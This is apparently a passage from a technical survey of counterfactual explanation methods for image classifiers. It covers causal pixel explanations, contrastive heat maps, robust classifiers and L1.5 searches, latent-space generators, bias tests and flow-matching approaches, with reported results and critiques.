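*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* avoids generators because it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. It takes pixel values from scans that the classifier has labelled as diseased, using two kinds of explanation defined in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A sufficient explanation is a pertinent positive where all other pixels are set to a baseline value, usually zero. A complete explanation is a sufficient one that also changes the label when its own pixels are set to the baseline in the original image.

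The tool ReX finds both kinds of explanation. It divides an image into four parts, covers every combination of them and records which combinations leave the label unchanged. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from other random divisions. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels and builds the explanation from that ranking.

To make a counterfactual for a scan labelled healthy, the method finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and lists the pixel values in that scan's explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, centred where the explanation lay in the diseased one, and moves each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list. If the scan reaches a distance limit before its label changes, the method tries a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, the method smooths the rectangle's hard edges. The published algorithm doesn't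 check the label again after smoothing, so users should check it themselves.

The paper tested the method on 560 brain scans in which a classifier had found no tumour and 277 skin photographs that another classifier had labelled benign. With complete explanations, the method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin photographs within a looser limit of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model changed more of the skin labels when larger changes were allowed. The GAN's outputs were much more alike than the original images, which suggests it had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture. Both generators ran with default settings on fairly small datasets, so they might do better with tuning.

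The paper claims that every change can be traced to causal evidence from the classifier. This is true of the pixel values, but the method discards their arrangement, so it transfers the brightness of a tumour without its shape or texture. A bright rectangle might change the label for reasons unrelated to the original explanation. Repeating the experiment with values from randomly chosen pixels would help show whether this happens, but the paper's comparisons don't include that control. The paper also argues that images used to check a classifier don't need to be clinically plausible, and leaves open whether clinicians would find its images useful.

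### Heat maps that compare two classes

An ordinary heat map often covers the whole object, whichever class it is meant to explain. To find the parts that distinguish a label from a chosen foil, *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) multiplies three maps at each location: the evidence for the label, the lack of evidence for the foil and the contribution to the classifier's confidence.

Suppose that a network labels a bird as a cardinal and the foil is a summer tanager, which is also red. The red breast might score 0.9 for cardinal, 0.9 for tanager and 0.4 for its contribution to confidence. If the highest tanager score anywhere in the image is 1, the breast's combined score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.4 = 0.036. A black patch on the face that scores 0.7 for cardinal, 0.1 for tanager and 0.9 for confidence gets 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.567. The face therefore stands out, even though the breast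 was stronger evidence for "cardinal". SCOUT then reverses the classes for a photograph of a tanager and shows the two highlighted regions side by side.

SCOUT doesn't search through swaps, so it is about 1,300 times faster than the method of Goyal and colleagues on VGG-16 and about 70 times faster on another network, ResNet-50. The gap is larger on VGG-16 partly because its finer 14 × 14 grid gives the exhaustive search 38,416 swaps to try per round instead of 2,401. SCOUT's regions were similar in quality to the other method's on ResNet-50 and somewhat better on VGG-16. But SCOUT never makes the suggested replacement, so it doesn't show that the label would change.

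In 2022, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed a heat map that compares a class with all the others at once. If $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for class $t$ and $y_s$ is the logit for class $s$, the contrastive map is

$$\phi^t_{\text{contrast}}=\phi^t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\phi^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{y_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ give likely rivals more influence. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the map for the top class subtracts 0.75 of the second class's map and 0.25 of the third's. Computing this takes no extra work, because the gradient of a probability $p_t$ already has the same form:

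$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla y_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Bigr)$$

For most gradient-based methods, a developer can therefore get the contrastive map, up to a scale factor, by starting from the probability instead of the logit.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments. One of these nudges the pixels in the directions given by a map and measures the effect on the classifier. They found that the published equation for the nudges had errors in its indexing and in how it limited the changes. The corrected version is

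$$x^{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Bigl(x^n+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\phi^t(x^n)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and the clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1 and within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The paper gave $\varepsilon$ as 0.001, but Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used 0.003. With these corrections, the results broadly matched: contrastive maps raised the probability and accuracy, while ordinary ones raised the logit. The heat maps themselves did not match, with much larger negative areas than in the original paper, perhaps because it didn't explain how it drew them.

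In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used bird photographs for which the network's second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as evidence for that class. The class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version. They consider such gains unsurprising, since a map computed from a probability should be good at identifying regions that affect it.

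The advantage mostly disappeared when one class dominated. For photographs where the network's second choice had a probability below 0.1, keeping the evidence for the top class left that class's share at 0.98 with either map. To learn why a confident network chose the wrong class, a developer would do better to subtract the map for the correct class directly, because the weighted version spreads the comparison over many unlikely classes.

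Eriksson and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and can mix information between distant patches as early as its first layer. Most of the contrastive Grad-CAM maps made no sense, probably because a position in a late layer no longer corresponds to the same position in the image. A technique that traces this mixing back through the layers gave more plausible maps. In a photograph containing rice and noodles, it highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for the other.

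## Using classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations

Region searches avoid invisible pixel noise by limiting what may change in the image. A developer can instead train the classifier until such noise no longer changes its label. An ordinary gradient search over pixels then usually has to make visible changes to change the label.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance:

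$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is normal training on the attacked images with their original labels. For a deep network the attack can only be approximate, so programmers run a few gradient steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four ImageNet classifiers trained with three attack steps, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. With three steps, each update of the weights takes about four gradient computations instead of one.

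In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust classifier to edit photographs, changing the pixels step by step to raise the score of another class. Horses gained stripes, and apples turned into oranges. Although their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, the same procedure produced recognisable features of many classes.

Some robust classifiers trained only on horses and zebras had learned to rely on the background, so changing an image to raise its zebra score did not produce a convincing zebra. Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns invisible to people, but the network can still learn visible shortcuts such as the background.

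### Why the gradients become readable

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute the effect to off-manifold robustness, which means that a network's output changes less when an image moves off the natural-image manifold than when it moves along it. They prove that, for very small random changes to the image, this property is equivalent to the gradient pointing mostly along the manifold.

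The example of the digit enlarged by copying its pixels shows why robust training might produce this property. Suppose that one value appears twice in every image, and that a linear classifier gives the two copies weights of 3 and −1. Because the copies are always equal, weights of 1 and 1 would give every real image the same score. But an attacker who can move each copy by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $4\varepsilon$ when the weights are 3 and −1, and by only $2\varepsilon$ when they are equal. Robust training therefore favours equal weights, which classify real images just as accurately. With weights of 3 and −1, 80% of the gradient's squared length lies in the direction that makes the copies differ, which never happens in a real image, whereas equal weights give a gradient with no component in that direction.

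Removing sensitivity along the manifold harms accuracy more than removing off-manifold sensitivity, because the network uses it to tell real horses from real zebras. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust. Sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. At higher levels of robustness, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at the intermediate level, judged by their similarity to the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more realistic.

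This is good evidence for the pattern, but not proof that robust training must produce it, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier. The theory also explains the horse and zebra failure. An ideal classifier's gradient is zero wherever the picture carries no information about the label. If zebras in the training data usually stand on dry grass, the grass does carry information, so there is no reason to expect the gradient to be zero there.

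*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of all images a network accepts as a given class has far too many dimensions, so almost any image is close to some member of the set. In the paper's tests, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets.

### Searching inside a ball

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, turned these gradients into an explanation method. The user picks a photograph $x_0$, a target class $k$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and the program solves

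$$\max_{x}\ \log p(k\mid x)\qquad\text{with } \|x-x_0\|_{1.5}\le\varepsilon \text{ and every value of } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This search maximizes the classifier's confidence in the target class within a fixed radius of the original image, rather than finding the smallest change that flips the label. The radius replaces the distance weight $C$, which has no direct meaning for a user.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) had already used a fixed budget with L2 distance. On ImageNet photographs, Boreiko and colleagues found that L2 changed the background along with the object, while L1 gave single pixels extreme colours. They chose a distance between the two:

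$$\|\delta\|_{1.5}=\Bigl(\sum_i|\delta_i|^{1.5}\Bigr)^{2/3}$$

Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the best change to each value under L1.5 is proportional to the square of its gradient, rather than to the gradient as under L2. A value with ten times the gradient therefore moves 100 times as far. In the earlier example with 1,500 large weights, L1.5 would move those values by 7.7 grey levels and all others by 0.08, compared with 4.3 and 0.4 under L2.

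Most attacks step along the gradient and then project the image back into the ball, but no efficient projection exists for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues use a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the ball. In each round, it finds the permitted image $s^k$ that would score highest if the classifier were linear, then moves part of the way there:

$$x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x^k+\gamma_k\,s^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{M}{2+\sqrt{k}}$$

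$M$ starts at 2 and shrinks by a quarter when progress stalls. If $M$ is still 2 at round 64, the image moves a fifth of the way. The program does five runs of 75 rounds and keeps the best, for a total of 375 rounds, compared with CEM's 9,000.

Their standard radius for ImageNet is 50. On a photograph with 150,528 values, this allows a change of 4.5 grey levels to every value, or a change of a tenth of the full range to 7% of the values. Some pairs of classes need a larger radius, so they recommend letting the user adjust it and watch the picture change. No radius they tried could turn a black-and-white football into a tennis ball, because too many pixels had to become yellow. The classifier's confidence in that case stayed below 80%, after a correction that makes confidence levels comparable. Successful images typically reach 97%, so a low final confidence is a useful warning that the change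 may have failed.

### Comparing the three distances

The main classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under L2, then briefly trained further against L1 and L∞ attacks. Boreiko and colleagues compared the distances in three ways. They computed one FID score using 10,000 counterfactuals of ordinary ImageNet photographs and another using pictures unlike the training data, then averaged the two. They also showed 18 machine-learning researchers counterfactuals of 94 images and asked which were realistic, which added meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. Finally, on 2,048 photographs with outlined objects, they measured how well the changed area overlapped the object, with 1 being a perfect match.

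| Distance | Average FID | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 22.6 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% | 0.05 |
| L1.5 | 14.8 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 0.38 |
| L2 | 15.5 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 0.35 |

L1 is clearly worst. L1.5 scores higher than L2 on subtlety (p = 0.00005) and realism (p = 0.02), and about the same on meaningful features. The p-values are so small only because the test treats every judgement as independent, although judgements by the same person or about the same picture are related. The difference in realism may not be significant under a stricter test. Even with L1.5, participants called most of the images unrealistic.

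The evaluation includes pictures unlike the training data because a method can get a good FID score by changing nothing. On ordinary photographs, the L1.5 search scored 9.4 with a non-robust ResNet-50, not far behind the 6.9 it scored with the robust network (lower is better), although the changes made with the non-robust network showed no features of the target class. On the unusual pictures, the search scored 50.3 with the non-robust network and 22.6 with the robust one.

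### Watermarks, cages and hands

Counterfactuals for the target class "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, repeatedly contained text-like marks. Boreiko and colleagues looked through the class's 1,300 training photographs and found 90 with watermarks, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. They added an imitation iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs and ran three classifiers on them. Precision here is the share of pictures a classifier labels "Granny Smith" that belong to the class.

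| Classifier | Accuracy | With watermark | Precision | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smith pictures. In that case, the number of other pictures wrongly labelled "Granny Smith" rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet. These numbers are small, since the test set would have about 30,000 pictures if all 1,000 classes were that size. The watermark makes the label "Granny Smith" more likely, but it is seldom enough on its own to produce that label.

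Two other shortcuts appeared in the same way. Changing an image of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" produced a grid, because many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. Counterfactuals for "tench" contained fingers and faces, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. L2 counterfactuals also showed all three shortcuts, so finding them doesn't require L1.5. L1 counterfactuals had too many artefacts to show them.

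In each case, a person had to notice something odd and then check the training data. The watermark test is the example to follow because it uses a measurement to test a suspicion about a picture.

### What robust training costs

The robust ResNet-50 was 18.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Newer robust networks have narrowed the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers averaged 73.1% accuracy, 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design and 17.9 below the best ordinary network, at 91.0%. The most attack-resistant one reached 78.8%. The ordinary scores come from the designs' original training recipes, not later improved ones, so the gap may be larger than 8.5 points. On the other hand, the newest robust network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the survey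 *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a network with about a billion parameters that reached 83.9%, or 71.0% under L∞ attack.

Those leaderboard networks are trained to resist L∞ attacks, which is not the best training for generating counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues tested an L∞-trained ResNet-50 with 62.4% accuracy, whose L1.5 counterfactuals had an average FID of 23.8. One further round of training against L1 and L∞ attacks improved the FID to 15.1 but lowered accuracy to 57.6%. Getting readable images from the most accurate robust classifier may therefore require giving up some of its accuracy.

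The quality of counterfactuals also depends on how robust the classifier is. On CIFAR-10, training with an L2 radius of 0.1 was too weak to produce good counterfactuals, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 produced similar-looking ones, and a radius of 1 produced more artefacts. This agrees with the intermediate level that Srinivas and colleagues found.

Even with a suitable network, the images can contain artefacts. The search uses its budget to raise one score, so it can keep deepening a colour or repeating a texture after the picture already shows the target class. It also works poorly when the scene has no place for the new object. In one example, it painted a ghostly crutch over a flagpole. Augustin and colleagues later compared the L1.5 method with their own diffusion method on the same robust network. The L1.5 images stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.20 against 0.35, but had a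 worse FID, 25.6 against 17.6.

Another network's confidence is not a reliable measure of such flaws. Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures with their robust classifier and measured the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But on FID, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. They suggest that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks as well.

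Readable gradients also don't mean that a robust classifier divides pictures into classes as people do. Reznik and colleagues used a GAN to make 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but any of the four could have matched people much more or less often than the others, and none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

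Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only close to natural images. Counterfactuals go beyond that range. The robust ResNet-50 was initially trained against L2 changes of up to 3, but its L1.5 counterfactuals at radius 50 had an average L2 size of 11. A convincing feature at that distance shows what the network associates with the class, which may differ from what people associate with it.

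### Explaining a different classifier

The main objection is that most people want to understand an ordinary classifier, while adversarial training produces a new network with different weights, lower accuracy and possibly different reasons for its labels. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that in a simple linear model, adversarial training with L1 or L2 perturbations increases reliance on shortcuts. With L∞ perturbations, this happens only if the shortcut features have a larger scale than the real ones. A shortcut in the robust network may thus be weaker or absent in the ordinary one.

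One option is to deploy the robust classifier itself, so that the explanation describes the network in use. This is reasonable where attacks are a real threat or losing a few points of accuracy matters little. It is hard to justify in cancer screening, for example, if the only benefit is a more readable explanation.

A developer can also use the robust network to generate hypotheses and test each one on the ordinary network, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark. The watermark affected the ordinary ResNet-50 more than the robust one. Cages and hands would need similar tests before anyone could conclude that an ordinary classifier relies on them. This approach can't find shortcuts that only the ordinary network uses, nor can it reveal invisible patterns, which adversarial training was meant to remove.

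Other methods explain an ordinary classifier and use a robust network only as a helper. Augustin and colleagues use the robust network's gradient to steer a diffusion model in directions that also raise the ordinary classifier's score. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to measure distance, so that a path between two images follows visible features. However, a helper, like a generator, can introduce its own biases into the image. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses no robust helper. It chooses the region to change with a heat map, keeps only part of the ordinary classifier's gradient, and relies on a diffusion model to make the result look real.

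## Searching the latent space of a GAN or an autoencoder

Searching the latent space instead of changing pixels directly can also avoid invisible noise, even if the classifier isn't robust. The search, as in CEM-MAF, starts from the original image's latent code and adjusts it until the classifier gives the decoded image a different label.

For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, the search may adjust only a few hundred numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values. Changing the latent code also usually produces another plausible image rather than the static that results from most pixel changes. However, the search can find only images that the generator can produce.

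The two common generators differ in how they obtain an image's code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has its own encoder, which maps the image to a code, and is trained so that similar codes decode to similar images. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It usually has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph takes a separate search, called inversion.

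### Following the gradient through the generator

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, adapted the usual counterfactual objective by replacing the changed image with a decoded one:

$$\min_z\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)+\lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),y'\bigr)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $z$ the code, $\mathcal{L}$ the distance between images and $\ell$ the classification loss. The search stops when the label switches to $y'$. For digits of 28 × 28 pixels, they used a VAE with a code of 100 numbers. As the search moved from a 5 to a 7, the classifier's label first changed to 8. Some of the images classified as 8 already looked like a 7 to a person, which showed where the classifier's boundaries differed from human judgement.

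Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, removed the distance term. Each step only raises the score of the target class:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

They edited face images of 256 × 256 pixels, each with 196,608 values, by changing a StyleGAN3 code of 512 numbers. One of the classifiers detected smiles with 91% accuracy. If its score for an image was below 0.5, they raised it to 0.75, and otherwise they lowered it to 0.25. The method has no distance weight to tune, but the step size and target score still affect how far the image moves. They wanted the method to be easy to implement, and did not benchmark it against a wide range of others.

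The chain rule shows what a small step in the code does to the pixels. If $J$ lists the rate at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code, then

$$x_{\text{new}}\approx x+\eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f(x)$$

where $x$ is the current decoded image. The factor $JJ^{\top}$ removes any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce. Faint speckle usually disappears at this stage.

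*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2023) searches the latent space of a normalizing flow, a generator that can be inverted exactly. A flow's code is as long as the image, and even static has a code, so the flow doesn't rule out unrealistic images, but it can make the search much less likely to reach them. Suppose that equal-sized small changes in the code move the image by 1 unit along the natural-image manifold but only 0.01 units across it. If the pixel gradient is 1 along the manifold and 10 across it, an ordinary step in pixel space goes mostly across. A small gradient step in the code instead moves the image in the direction of the pixel gradient multiplied by $JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. This scales the two parts by 1 and 0.0001, so the new step has 1 unit along the manifold and 0.001 across it.

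### Reconstruction error in the difference image

A flow reproduces the original image exactly, apart from rounding, but a VAE or an inverted GAN usually doesn't. The difference between the counterfactual and the original therefore has two parts:

$$G(z')-x=\bigl[G(z')-G(z)\bigr]+\bigl[G(z)-x\bigr]$$

The search made the first change. The second is reconstruction error, which would be there even if the search had done nothing.

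This error can also change the classifier's output. In an example from Goldwasser and Hooker, a network mistook a 6 for a 0 and gave "6" a probability of 0.15. Encoding the digit as 64 numbers and decoding it raised the probability to 0.27. The search then raised it to 0.70, so reconstruction accounted for more than a fifth of the total increase. In their face experiments, inversion altered one person's profile, another's eyes and a third's hair. A viewer who saw only the original and the counterfactual could mistake any of these alterations for the reason the label changed.

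Blur often occurs because an autoencoder can't store fine detail and fills in an average instead. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) reduced this blur by training their VAE to match the internal features of another network instead of individual pixels. For counterfactuals of a smile classifier, this lowered the FID from 55.9 to 29.4.

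It helps to show the original, its reconstruction $G(z)$ and the counterfactual $G(z')$ side by side, and to compute the difference image from the last two. The classifier should also label the reconstruction. If that label differs from the original's, reconstruction changed it before the search began, so the search can't explain the original label. Adding $G(z')-G(z)$ to the original can restore lost detail, but the classifier then has to label the combined image too.

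### Training the generator with the classifier

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a generator in advance to avoid a separate search for each image. They divide the range of classifier scores into equal steps, then give the generator an image's code and the step that the new image should reach. With steps of 0.1, a user could start from a face that scores 0.25 for "smiling" and request versions that score about 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85.

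During training, a second network penalises unrealistic images, and a loss penalises any gap between the requested score and the classifier's score. Two more losses help preserve the rest of the picture. One trains the generator to reproduce the original when the requested score is unchanged, and the other trains it to recover the original after changing the score and changing it back.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared this method with xGEM and their own method, DiVE, on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. The table gives the FID scores.

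| Property classified | xGEM | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 106.3 | 35.8 | 29.4 |
| Young | 117.9 | 53.4 | 33.8 |

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, 2021) introduced StylEx, which also trains its generator with the classifier but looks for separate properties that affect the score. It uses StyleGAN, in which lists of style numbers control successive layers of the image. The generator is trained to produce an image that resembles the original and receives the intended classifier output. As Goldwasser and Hooker describe it, StylEx then changes the style numbers one at a time. If changing one number raises the probability of "old" from 0.2 to 0.7, while changing another raises it only to 0.25, the first gives the more useful explanation. A person can look at the images to see what that number controls.

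Testing one latent number at a time works best when each number controls one visible property. It can miss features that matter only in combination, just as removing half an eye at a time can hide the classifier's reliance on eyes.

### When several attributes change together

A code is entangled if changing one property in it also changes others. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested two hair-colour classifiers for gender bias. They trained one on all CelebA faces with black or blond hair, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. The counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender, as measured by a separate network, in 17% of cases with the first classifier and 43% with the second.

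The difference correctly identified the biased classifier, but the 17% is harder to interpret. With the first classifier, changing black hair to blond also turned 46% of the men into women, whereas changing blond hair to black turned only 5% of the women into men. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so the generator may have learned to draw blond hair with a woman's face. The classifier may have learned the same association from the same photographs, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

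Rodríguez and colleagues repeated this kind of test with smile classifiers. They trained one on smiling men and unsmiling women, and another on data without this bias. The table shows how often counterfactuals changed the person's gender. The last column gives the rate expected from each classifier's measured bias. "xGEM+" is xGEM with DiVE's autoencoder design.

| Classifier and target | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Expected |
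|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, smiling | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, not smiling | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, smiling | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, not smiling | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

All three methods changed gender more often with the biased classifier, but they greatly understated its bias. They also changed some people's gender when the classifier's output depended little or not at all on gender. A single counterfactual that changes gender is therefore weak evidence of bias. A better test would compare how often gender changes for two classifiers, or change only the suspected attribute and check whether the score changes.

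DiVE tries to reduce entanglement by training its VAE to represent different properties with different numbers. It also searches for several explanations at once. If $\epsilon_i$ is the change to the code for explanation $i$, it adds the penalty

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\left(\frac{\epsilon_i^{\top}\epsilon_j}{\|\epsilon_i\|_2\,\|\epsilon_j\|_2}\right)^2}$$

This penalty is zero when all the changes are at right angles to each other and grows as they become more alike. Other penalties keep each image close to the original and limit how many numbers change.

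Explanations can look different and still all be obvious, such as several ways of adding a smile to change the output of a smile classifier. DiVE therefore measures how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier and groups the numbers accordingly. Each explanation may change only one group, so most explanations cannot change the most influential properties.

For a classifier of "young" faces, the best version of DiVE produced non-trivial explanations 51% of the time, compared with 19% for xGEM+ and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration. An explanation counted as non-trivial if it fooled the classifier but not a second network trained on a different collection of faces. The classifier gets these images wrong, so they are adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition. They are useful for finding faults, but they don't show which features the classifier mainly relies on, because DiVE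 deliberately steers most explanations away from those features.

### Reflecting the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues use the classifier itself as the encoder. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the list of features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. In this feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the method treats it as a mirror. If $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and constant terms, the features move to

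$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^{\top}z+b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the two classes tie, and at $k=1$ their relative scores are reversed. If the original has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two classes, its reflection has 0.1 and 0.9. The published formula omits one division by the length of $w$, so it gives an exact reflection only when that length is 1. With more than two classes, the method uses a further numerical search to find the reflected point.

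A trained generator then draws an image for each point, which gives a gradual transition between the classes. The classifier's final features lack fine detail, so the first high-resolution images were blurry. Chowdhury and colleagues added connections that pass detail from earlier layers, and used a heat map to limit where the image may change. Without a way to edit the detail, the connections mostly copied the original, and only 3% of the images received the target label, compared with 94% for the full method.

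That result comes from faces of 224 × 224 pixels, with a classifier that detected slightly open mouths with 84% accuracy. Mirror-CFE's images had an FID of about 9, against 35 for C3LT, an earlier GAN method, although C3LT changed the label of every image. After a slight blur meant to remove invisible perturbations, 87% of Mirror-CFE's images just past the boundary still had the target label, compared with 81% for C3LT.

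Even when it uses the classifier's features, a generator trained against a classifier can learn to change the label by adding invisible noise, which is the problem it was supposed to prevent. This happened when Chowdhury and colleagues trained their generator with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the original image. They replaced the penalty with one that also compares distances to real images of the target class.

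### Moving images with flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to give a direction of travel at each point, so that following the directions turns one collection of data into another. LeapFactual applies this to latent codes. It first moves a code backwards under its current label $y$, which removes information about that class, and then forwards under the target label $y'$:

$$z_{\text{lift}}=z+\gamma\int_1^0 v(z_t,t,y)\,dt,\qquad z_{\text{new}}=z_{\text{lift}}+\gamma\int_0^1 v(z_t,t,y')\,dt$$

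Here $v$ is the direction given by the network. With $\gamma=1$, one leap replaces all the class information. A smaller $\gamma$ replaces part of it, and the method repeats the leap until the label changes. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works for classifiers that provide no gradients.

On 28 × 28 digits, Cao and colleagues reached the target label in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for gradient search using the same VAE. They attribute the gap mainly to gradients that become too small to guide the search. They measure how close each counterfactual is to the reconstructed digit, so their measurements leave out reconstruction error.

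They also edited faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to add or remove smiles, using a model called CLIP in place of a human judge. Five leaps changed the label of 71% of 1,024 faces, and 20 leaps changed 99%, while the LPIPS distance from the original rose from 0.149 to 0.180. Because StyleGAN3 generated all the starting faces, the experiment doesn't show how well the method preserves a real person's identity.

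An optional stage keeps adding features of the target class after the label has changed. Cao and colleagues call the resulting images "reliable" because they are more likely to actually belong to the new class. The image from before this stage is more informative for someone checking the classifier, because the features added later weren't needed to change the label.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) applies flow matching directly to pixels, which avoids encoding and decoding. During training, it uses a VAE to pair images from one class with similar images from another. The network learns to move between the images in each pair, and a further loss rewards changing the label the classifier assigns.

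The method was tested only on MNIST and on the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, every counterfactual received the target label. The FID measured against real images of the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for C3LT. Without the loss that involves the classifier, 68.9% of the counterfactuals still received the target label, so much of the change comes from general differences between the classes rather than from what this classifier responds to.

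In most of the examples Sevellec and colleagues show, the label changes early, and the remaining steps make the image look more like the new class. A developer should save the first image with the new label as well as the final one. The method would be hard to extend to ImageNet, which has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, and training it there exceeded Sevellec and colleagues' computing budget.

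### Missing features and new classifiers

If a generator's training images contained no watermarks, it probably can't produce one, even if adding a watermark would change the classifier's label. A failed search may therefore mean that the classifier doesn't use a feature or that the generator can't produce it. To distinguish the two, one can encode and decode some images that contain the feature. If the feature is missing from the decoded images, the search can't show whether the classifier uses it.

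Generators can sometimes produce images of things outside their training data. Rodríguez and colleagues trained an autoencoder on some letters of the alphabet and found useful explanations for a classifier of other letters. But the images were black and white and only 32 × 32 pixels, and different letters share many of the same strokes, so the result gives no reason to expect a generator trained on faces to produce convincing images of birds.

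The methods also differ in what a developer has to train again when the classifier changes.

| Method | Training needed for a new classifier |
|---|---|
| xGEM, DiVE, Goldwasser and Hooker's search | None |
| Progressive Exaggeration, StylEx | Encoder and generator |
| Mirror-CFE | Generator |
| LeapFactual, CounterFlow | Flow network |

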